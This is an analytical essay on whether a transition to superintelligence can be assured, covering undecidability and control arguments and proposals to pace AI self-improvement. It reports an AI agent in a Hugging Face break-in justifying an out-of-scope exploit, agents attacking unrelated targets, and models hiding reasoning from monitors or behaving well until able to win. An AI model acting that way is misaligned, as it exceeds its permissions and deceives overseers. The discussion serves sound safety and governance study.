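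Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think the restrictions would make an AI useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. They don't prove this, and it seems doubtful. An AI that models an epidemic has to run long calculations, but its developers can give each calculation a time limit. If the limit is a billion steps, anyone can find out whether T finishes in time by running it for that many steps. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose something similar in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and would instead build AI from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, with a guarantee that it always halts.

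A simpler way around Rice's theorem is to let the checker sometimes answer "don't know", because the theorem rules out only a checker that is always right and always answers yes or no. Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking chips would work this way, though they would reject some safe programs. This is acceptable for quality assurance, because a developer needs only one good design that passes.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises a different objection to the argument. He developed a formal theory of the traits people might want in a machine, such as being contained or moral, and found that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether it is possible to decide if a machine has such a trait. Deciding this may still be impossible, but the theorem leaves the question open more often than Alfonseca and colleagues suppose.

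They conclude that, in the best case, people would have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". If the rate were one in a million for each generation of AI, the chance of at least one error in fifty generations would be about one in 20,000. The argument therefore rules out only perfect assurance. CSER concedes that complex programs can still have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice. This is a serious problem, but no theorem shows that it must be permanent.

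### Systems that rewrite themselves

Self-improvement makes the problem harder because the program that was checked is soon replaced by a modified one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system certified safe now, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe through a change. He concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped evolving can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system would no longer be general.

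He also considers appointing a second AGI to supervise the first. He argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself have to be a general AI, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end.

A quality-assured singularity doesn't need what the theorem rules out, which is a certificate issued today that covers whatever a system later becomes. Its developers would stop at each generation and check the new version before running it, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. In his argument about an endless chain of supervisors, he also assumes that a supervisor must be as intelligent as what it checks, which isn't true of a small proof-checking program.

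Verification may still take too long to be practical. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects results on how much work it takes. For one common type of neural network, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst cases and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. But nobody has shown that a superintelligence would be among them, so developers would have to design it for verification from the start, and rivals who skipped that work could probably move faster.

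Großmann also doubts that people can keep the standard fixed, because AI may change the values they use to judge it. For instance, after years of dealing with AI agents, the public may accept a degree of machine independence that it would have rejected at the outset. A later system could then pass a test that an earlier one would have failed, without being any safer. He recommends judging alignment against targets fixed in advance. That would at least make such a shift visible, though people would still have to decide whether to update the targets.

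### Safety against control

Yampolskiy draws on impossibility results from many fields, but his central proof is his own. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" He then compares four types of control, in which the passenger has less say as the car gets better at looking after them. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has calculated that a workout would do them good.

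He argues that neither end of this range is acceptable. People who keep explicit control can give dangerous or contradictory orders. An AI told to "Disobey!" can't comply, because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. If people delegate everything, they have no control. The settings in between trade one problem for the other, so humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

The "Disobey!" paradox shows that no machine can carry out every conceivable order, but this limit is fairly harmless. A calculator can't divide by zero either, yet people don't consider it out of control, because it just displays an error. Control and safety do trade off, but giving up a little control can sometimes add a lot of safety. For example, elevator passengers choose the floor but can't make the elevator move while the doors are open.

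Yampolskiy himself thinks an AI could be very beneficial and present "only a limited degree of risk". He rejects this as a solution because he believes safety can't be partial when humanity's existence is at stake. But a standard of zero risk would rule out every option, including never building advanced AI, since pandemics and asteroids would remain. Once people accept some risk, they have to decide how much, and his proof doesn't help with that because it rules out only perfect assurance.

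Two of his other points are stronger. First, computer scientists normally try to show that a problem is solvable before they commit resources to solving it, and he could find no proof or rigorous argument that anyone can control a superintelligence, even in principle. Second, he stresses malicious use, quoting a proof that begins with an AI already verified as safe. Somebody extracts its code, removes the safeguards and distributes the altered version so widely that nobody can recall it. Verifying the original doesn't prevent this. Whether it could happen depends on who can get the code and enough computing power to run it, so assuring a company's own systems is only part of quality assurance.

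### Would evolution defeat any safeguard?

A different argument allows that developers might align a superintelligence perfectly at the start, and concludes that it would destroy life anyway. Its proponents call it substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the material that machines are made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, their introduction to the theory, limits it to AI systems extensive enough to maintain themselves without people. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the reasoning in nine steps, which reduce to these:

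1. No system can foresee all the effects of its actions, or of repairing, upgrading and copying its own parts.
2. Some of the unforeseen changes will make parts of the system spread more than its original goals require.
3. Selection favors those parts, simply because whatever spreads becomes more common.
4. Preventing this would take more control than any system could possibly have.
5. Machines need conditions that are deadly to living things, and they have a competitive advantage over them.
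6. A self-maintaining AI will therefore end up making the Earth uninhabitable, whatever its first goals were.

This differs from the more familiar worry that an AI with almost any goal will seek power because power is useful. *The convergent dynamic we missed* attributes that kind of power-seeking to optimization inside the AI, whereas the pressure in this argument comes from outside, through selection among the AI's parts. Similarly, a tumor grows because its cells are good at multiplying, without any plan to kill the patient.

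The argument depends almost entirely on its fourth step. The post leaves the proof of that step out of scope and takes no position on whether the theory as a whole is true. A simple calculation shows that selection need not overcome control. Suppose one part in a million becomes growth-oriented in each maintenance cycle, and such parts multiply 10% faster than the rest. If inspections remove 5% of them per cycle, their share is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, each cycle, and they eventually take over. If inspections remove 20%, the multiplier is 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, and their share levels off at about eight in a million. Inspections must remove more than about 9% per cycle to prevent a takeover.

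Accidental copying errors are even easier to suppress. If each stored copy of an instruction has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies fails about three times in a million, and a vote among five about once in 100 million.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *What if alignment is not enough*, one person argued that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by spending extra resources on backups, and that a superintelligence should be better at this than people are. A proponent of the impossibility argument accepted that engineers can correct individual bits with high confidence and that backups work well in aeronautics, where the code isn't constantly changing. A self-improving AI would change its code all the time. Restoring a backup would return it to an earlier state, but wouldn't show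 whether something it had since learned was an improvement or the start of a problem.

The removal rate in the calculation also wouldn't stay fixed. Parts that are hard to detect would survive more often, much as antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that resist them. A new variant that inspections caught only 5% of the time would spread even though they caught 20% of all the others. Error correction therefore requires new ways of detecting faults to appear faster than new ways of evading detection. The proponents argue that failures happen wherever nobody thought to look. They point to Boeing, which lost a door from an aircraft in flight after two crashes had already led to closer scrutiny.

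They are right that control is never complete, but the fourth step depends on the much stronger claim that, in every possible design, errors accumulate faster than anyone can correct them. Aviation is a poor example of this, because flying has become far safer over the decades even as aircraft have become more complex. Elephants are another counterexample. They have roughly a hundred times as many cells as people, each of which could turn cancerous, yet they don't get a hundred times as much cancer because larger animals evolved better ways of suppressing it.

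The fifth step is also weaker than it looks. Chip factories use chemicals and temperatures that would kill people, but people can work in them because the dangerous processes are sealed off. Machines would make the whole planet deadly only if they expanded without limit, which again assumes that nothing can restrain them.

If the theory were sound, no transition to a self-maintaining AI could be assured, because passing every check at the start would only postpone the disaster. The theory wouldn't apply to an AI that still depended on people for its power, repairs and chips. According to the post, the argument doesn't rely on infinite time, but the post doesn't estimate how fast the drift would be. If it took a million years, people would have plenty of time to notice it. For now, substrate-needs convergence is a reason to keep checking an AI long after its release and to be cautious about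 letting machines run their own supply chains.

### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more practical argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers have to work out their safety methods on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, then apply them to one that is strong enough. That system will differ from the earlier ones in ways nobody has been able to test, and the methods have to work the first time because nobody will be around to fix them if they fail. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't call back for repairs. Yampolskiy likewise writes that people may have several chances at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest.

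Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded correctly in space on its only try, even though the failure of any one of more than 300 parts could have ended the mission. But its engineers had tested the parts on the ground for years and understood the physics, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory.

The main reply is that the change from weak to strong AI need not happen all at once. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, safety methods need only small extensions each time, and developers can learn from failures along the way. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good example. Großmann quotes an AI agent involved, which wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible, other agents were doing it and "We should continue". The agent explained its misaligned decision in plain English and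 was not capable enough to do irreparable damage.

Small steps alone don't remove the danger. If engineers test a bridge by driving heavier and heavier trucks across it, one truck will eventually be too heavy, however small the increases. The method is safe only if cracks appear before the bridge collapses and somebody is looking for them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI with the wrong goals to behave well until it could win. If they are right, small steps would give no such warning.

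The outcome then depends on whether AI learns to conceal bad intentions before people learn to detect them. There is evidence that concealment comes early. Großmann cites findings that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can encourage it to hide what it is doing, and that models trained on descriptions of safety tests refuse more harmful requests in those tests. But researchers found this in weak systems, which is how learning step by step is supposed to work. Developers usually catch a clumsy deceiver before a skilled one exists, which gives them a chance to respond. If they respond by training away the visible signs, however, they may produce the skilled deceiver themselves.

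The book also argues from evolution that shaping a mind for one result can give it quite different goals. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Critics answer that animal breeding is a closer comparison. Breeders watch the results and keep selecting, and they have produced dogs that are reliably friendly to people. If people were bred for friendliness in the same way, with the friendliest and smartest doing the selecting, the method might keep working well beyond present human ability, though it might also break down at some unknown point above that.

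Yudkowsky does not claim that the problem is unsolvable. In a remark Yampolskiy quotes, he says that with 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of solving it eventually. In 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, called for AI development to stop until people have solved alignment. If he and Soares are right, an assured transition is possible in principle, but developers can't achieve it by testing weaker systems and hoping the results carry over. They would need something closer to the telescope engineers' understanding before taking the dangerous step.

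### Can safety measures make things worse?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and wants some chalk for her hands. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. They think AI safety may work in the same way, and offer four premises:

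- A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. They suggest counting as a failure any event that kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first failure.
- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't adopt the safety measures.

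Suppose that without a safety measure, AI is sure to fail and do 3 units of damage. With the measure, any failure comes later, when AI is more powerful, and does 8. If failure is certain either way, the measure raises the expected damage from 3 to 8, and Cappelen and colleagues are right to reject it. But if the measure also cuts the chance of failure to 30%, the expected damage is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, less than the original 3. The measure is worthwhile whenever it brings the chance of failure below 3/8, or 37.5%. Their conclusion therefore depends on failure being certain, or close to it.

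Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to think that control is impossible. Every safeguard relies somewhere on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can get. Near-perfect safety also requires precision that causing damage does not. Even if AI strengthened the safeguards as fast as it increased the danger, the balance between them would fluctuate. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Even if Superman is usually ahead, Luthor has to get ahead only once, and the later that happens, the more damage he will do.

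These are good reasons to expect some risk every year, but whether that adds up to certainty depends on how long the period is and how the risk changes. A constant risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 3% over thirty years and more than 99% over five thousand. Replying to critics of a related paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say in *AI Survival Stories* that they are considering alignment failure over thousands of years, where near-certainty is much easier to defend. If the risk instead starts at 10% a year and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%.

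But falling risk is not enough if the stakes rise just as quickly. If the possible damage doubles each year while its probability halves, each year adds nearly the same expected damage as the last, until the damage can get no worse. Cappelen and colleagues are right that safety has to improve faster than danger grows, which is a demanding requirement.

Their second premise has a different weakness, which one of their own examples shows. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and somebody can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much bigger, because the town is now hit first, but it is obviously still right to save the village. They answer that the later disasters are less certain with AI, and that a small disaster might frighten people into preventing a large one. That is possible, but it depends on learning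 from failure, which Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't rely on, and it also requires somebody to let the small disaster happen.

If failure were certain, the argument would rule out any assured transition, because no developer could honestly find that the next step met a safety standard. But nobody has shown that failure is certain. The argument does apply to measures that work like the climber's chalk. A technique that makes a stronger model behave well enough to sell, without making it much less likely to fail badly later, may well increase the danger. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI safety a climb to armageddon* noted that the main measure many safety advocates want is a pause, which the climber example fits very badly. A review that can refuse the next model keeps AI at a level where failure would do less harm until somebody has checked the safeguards.

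## Could the speed of AI self-improvement be limited?

A review that can block a new model works only if it finishes before the company uses that model to build its successor. By late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two competitors in a race, were both asking for limits on the pace of AI development that would give reviewers more time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a waiting period between generations of models. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a limit on how far AI may surpass people. Others would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or stop the research altogether.

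### Why checks take time

Some checks go faster with more computers. For example, a company can run a million test conversations overnight. But people also have to read the strange results and argue about what they mean, engineers have to trace faults and retrain the model, and some failures appear only after weeks of ordinary use. If a review takes 30 days and AI can reduce 20 of them to almost nothing, the review still takes about 10 days. If AI has also made research ten times faster, researchers make as much progress in those 10 days as they used to make in 100.

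Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Today's models do show the relevant faults, so researchers can use extra time well. He believes that even a year or two more before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

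Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. Then, in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

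### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

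Anthropic also adopted a shorter version on its own, as an experiment. According to the commitment quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Anthropic will not apply any model that advances the frontier to research aimed at making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

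The fourteen-day wait contains ten working days, the same time METR had for its preliminary check of a single ability in Claude Mythos 5.1. That is enough for a first look at a model, but probably not for finding a serious fault, correcting it and retesting the model.

The rule also needs a definition of a new model. If it applied only to models at least 10% more capable than the last, a company could make eight improvements of 9% each, roughly doubling capability, without having to wait. This is realistic because developers can keep improving one model through further training instead of starting a new one. Anyone enforcing the rule would have to measure the total gain since the last wait.

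The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the 60-day clock only when the company releases the model to the public. AdamYedidia (2026) summarizes the reasoning in *Dwarkesh on public model release*: public release is dangerous, but using a model for self-improvement is more dangerous, so a company that doesn't trust its model enough to release it shouldn't use it for self-improvement. Patel's version would give reviewers the kind of evidence METR relied on for Claude Opus 4.6, which the public had already used for weeks. But it would also give companies a reason to rush releases, so it would need a release check that they couldn't hurry.

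### What fourteen days buys

A fixed minimum wait between generations rules out a finite-time singularity in a model where each generation builds the next, because it breaks Ord's Zeno condition. Growth can still be enormous. Suppose capability doubles with each generation and building one takes no time apart from the wait. A 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, for about 67-million-fold growth (2^26). A 60-day wait allows six, for 64-fold growth, and a 90-day wait allows four, for 16-fold growth. The wait also doesn't limit the size of each step. If every generation were ten times as capable as the last, a 90-day wait would allow 10,000-fold growth in a year.

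How much the wait matters depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. This table shows the number of generations a year if each can start only after the previous one has finished its wait:

| Time to design and train a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 |

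A large training run can now take three months or more, so a 14-day wait changes little. If the cycle shrank to a day, the same rule would cut the number of generations by more than 90%. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to stop the chain reaction from accelerating. The comparison is fair, since the wait has the most effect when the process is fastest.

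But the table overstates the effect, because research doesn't stop during the wait. The company carries on with its previous model. A small change to the growth equation from earlier captures this:

dA/dt = cA(t − w)^p

Here A(t − w) is the capability of the best model that has already waited w days. Progress during any period of w days depends only on models that existed before the period began, so it must be finite. This rules out a finite-time singularity even if p is above 1.

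The slowdown is modest, though. Suppose p = 1, AI does all the research, companies now use each improvement immediately, and capability doubles every 110 days, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizons. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the doubling time to about 119 days, a 60-day wait to 146 and a 90-day wait to 162.

More detailed forecasts also show modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate when AI will fully automate AI research and when it will be able to do nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid growth would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the white-collar milestone by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay research automation by about two months and the white-collar milestone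 by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock used the same model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Because the two analyses share a model, their similar results are not independent confirmation.

Häggström used simpler arithmetic to criticize the 14-day waits harshly. If six more generations lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six waits would delay it by 84 days, or less if there is progress during the waits. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down a little.

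None of these figures comes close to the year or two that Amodei thinks would help. The main benefit of the 14-day rule may be practice, which is partly why Lifland welcomes it. Anthropic will have to decide which models the rule covers, keep researchers from using them and show evaluators that the ban held, all of which a longer wait would also require.

### Ceilings on capability

Of these proposals, a ceiling comes closest to making capability growth stable because it would hold capability at a set level, whereas a waiting period only slows growth.

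Altman and Brockman's November statement, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposed that limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. It also proposed that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards in place before passing each threshold. They wanted a ceiling even if alignment succeeds, because something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Even if a superintelligence were perfectly loyal, people who couldn't follow its reasons would be unable to tell its good advice from bad.

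Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

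Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it is an odd choice for a safety limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a dangerous improvement might not change its perplexity. A company could also stay within the limit by making its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages. And a limit on each model does not restrict how many copies run at once, so a million copies just within the limit might together do things no single model could.

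Constantin notes that OpenAI did not propose a number for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. In December Altman went a little further and called for common limits on "how fast and how far" self-improvement may go. Stanciuc reports that Altman called himself a natural accelerationist and said he regretted reaching this conclusion.

### Caps on computing power

Lifland prefers to cap the computing power used for AI research. Inspectors can count chips without agreeing on how intelligent a model is, and the cap applies before anyone has built something dangerous. The AI Futures Project also thinks that using safety cases to set the pace is the wrong method for now. This fits METR's finding that even a detailed safety case could not rule out misalignment. If progress depends on evidence that nobody can judge, companies and regulators will argue over every model.

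A regulator might require a company with a million chips to use at least 800,000 for its customers, leaving at most 200,000 for experiments, training and running AI researchers. If the company then halved the computation each AI researcher needs, the same chips could run twice as many. The regulator would have to keep lowering this cap as efficiency improved just to hold the number of AI researchers constant.

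How well a cap works also depends on whether useful experiments need more computing power in proportion to the largest training runs, which nobody has settled. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if they do, better software alone can't drive a runaway. A cap would then be powerful. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, a cap would be much weaker, though it would still slow things down.

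### Halts

Two companies have already stopped some work for safety reasons. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It did this "at a real competitive cost", according to the statement Constantin quotes.

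These pauses show that a leading company can stop and restart. But they were short, and OpenAI itself decided when the problem was fixed. A company that halts only after an incident also relies on the incident being survivable.

Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining (the first and usually longest phase of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (parameters), and said it was not responding to a particular incident. Six weeks is three times as long as 14 days, but Lifland's model predicts that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because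 research continues during the delay, and training can use what the researchers learn in that time.

Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development. He thinks it is infeasible, says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and believes that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

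### Why nobody wants to wait alone

Two developers each decide whether to wait for safety checks or to race. In this table the numbers are invented, higher is better, and the leader's result comes first:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Leader races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival waits, the leader gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If the rival races, the leader gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. Racing is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

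An enforced rule can change this. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d and the penalty is F, racing reduces a developer's expected payoff by dF. Both developers do better by waiting when dF is more than 1. With a penalty of 4, inspectors would need to catch more than one cheat in four.

The developers' beliefs about danger matter just as much. If unchecked AI also threatens the company that builds it, racing against a rival who waits might be worth only 2. Each developer then does best to wait if its rival waits, and will wait if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. Promises that outsiders can verify may then be enough without heavy penalties.

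How soon a leader falls behind by waiting alone depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is 90 days ahead and loses 14 days per generation to an unrestrained rival has six days left after six generations, and falls behind in the seventh. A 90-day lead is realistic. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its users can ignore any waiting period. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead may be longer.

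The lead would last longer if research continued with older models. Gould and Bostock estimate that a company waiting alone would lose a total of 37 days of a 90-day lead with 14-day waits, and 126 days with 60-day waits, which would put it behind. This is consistent with Amodei's offer that Anthropic would wait 14 days on its own, but 60 to 90 days only under a law that binds everyone. Häggström considers the offer morally inadequate. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

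The research organization Forethought, in an article on how companies' safety policies could cover AI that speeds up AI research, proposes a compromise in which a company would work out how fast it could safely advance and commit not to go faster, unless keeping that commitment would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The word "demonstrably" is important because without that requirement, two companies that each considered the other less cautious could both claim the exception, and the limit would restrain neither.

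Amodei also relies on a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify this.

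### Turning promises into rules

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors don't slow AI development by themselves, but without someone inside a company, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept a promise to wait.

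Amodei wants these outsiders to have roughly the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do. He also thinks some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. His outline of a law would let the government block public releases and internal training or use if the risk was unacceptable.

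He opposes using such a law to stop states from going further, or to shield companies that comply from lawsuits over harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. A waiting period that protected a company from liability could become a formality and leave nobody at the company with much reason to use the 60 days well.

Regulators would also need to know when to tighten a limit. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, argue that the necessary data are mostly inside the companies. For example, Anthropic reported that its AI did 1% of the company's research work on its own, with only high-level human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues also cite estimates of r, the returns to research effort, which corresponds to λ divided by β in Jones's equation. Progress accelerates after full automation if r is above 1, and the central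 estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster than it is now within about a year and a half. The data behind these estimates are thin, which is one reason to demand more data.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, who oversees the AI and what goes wrong. Outside evaluators might examine a model before the company uses it internally. Governments could also limit how much capability increases in a given period. This would close a gap in the waiting period, because a company allowed one doubling every 90 days could increase capability at most 16-fold in a year, however many steps it took. Agreeing on a scale would be difficult, because a doubling on one benchmark may be a small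 gain on another.

They also propose ways to pause particular AI research jobs in data centers, and tests on networks with no outside connection. But they warn that a government could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favorite. The danger is real in a field with so few companies. OpenAI says competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and shared limits written by the leading companies could end up protecting their position.

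### An agreement between the United States and China

A national law would leave Chinese developers free to race. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and therefore requires an international agreement. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. He welcomed a new hotline between the American and Chinese governments for reporting AI incidents.

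Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a much stricter deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, far fewer than developers already use for their leading models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need monitoring. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, but people could keep using existing AI.

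Neither country would have to trust the other's word, because the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onward and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in ordinary training, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold. Inspectors can therefore ignore small clusters. But a thousand hidden chips could reach the threshold in 12 days. Companies have bought millions of advanced AI chips, so losing track of even a tiny fraction of them could let someone break the ban.

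Inspectors would also have to confirm what the registered chips are doing. Suppose an operator records all its work and says that it is only answering customers' questions. Inspectors could pick 300 stretches of the record at random and run the same computations again. If 1% of the stretches were false, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would catch an operator who lies about a known data center, but to find a secret one, governments would depend on chip records, unusual electricity use, spies and employees willing to report violations.

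Fixed thresholds also weaken with time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, after three years developers could achieve with 10^24 operations what takes 27 times as many today. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, even though research is much harder to police. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

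### Limiting control instead of intelligence

Some researchers think all these proposals aim at the wrong target. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, represents what an AI agent can do in the world as:

IKC + KC + C

I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Each is a score from 0 to 1. The expression equals C(IK + K + 1), so an agent with no control has no effect, however intelligent it is. If intelligence is zero, the effect is still KC + C. A mediocre AI with the password to a dam's floodgates can do more harm than a brilliant one that can only answer questions about poetry. Luuk would therefore restrict permissions and keep dangerous knowledge secret.

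The formula makes control decisive by construction, so it illustrates his view rather than proving it. He supports it with a calculation about discovery. An agent picks a productive idea on purpose with probability s, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction f of the ideas are productive. Its chance of success at each attempt is:

s + (1 − s)f

If f is 0.1, an agent with s = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with s = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the better agent is 4.8 times faster. As productive ideas get rarer, its advantage approaches a limit of nine times (0.9/0.1). Both agents also need the same time to test an idea. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best available idea took 902 units of time in a slow physical setting and 9.4 in a digital one.

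This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could invent a new weapon over a weekend, since it would have to wait for experiments. It is a weaker reason to expect slow self-improvement, because the simulated agent tests ideas one after another and never becomes more intelligent, whereas an AI company can run thousands of experiments at once and use the results to build a better researcher. Much AI research is also digital, and Luuk concedes that the bottlenecks are weakest in purely digital fields.

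His simulations also support waiting periods. When some steps required slow authorization, the advantage of a highly intelligent agent over an ordinary one in the digital setting fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The intelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so authorization delays took up a much larger share of its time. A mandatory wait before a new model may work on its successor is a delay of this kind.

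## What would society need to stay stable during the change?

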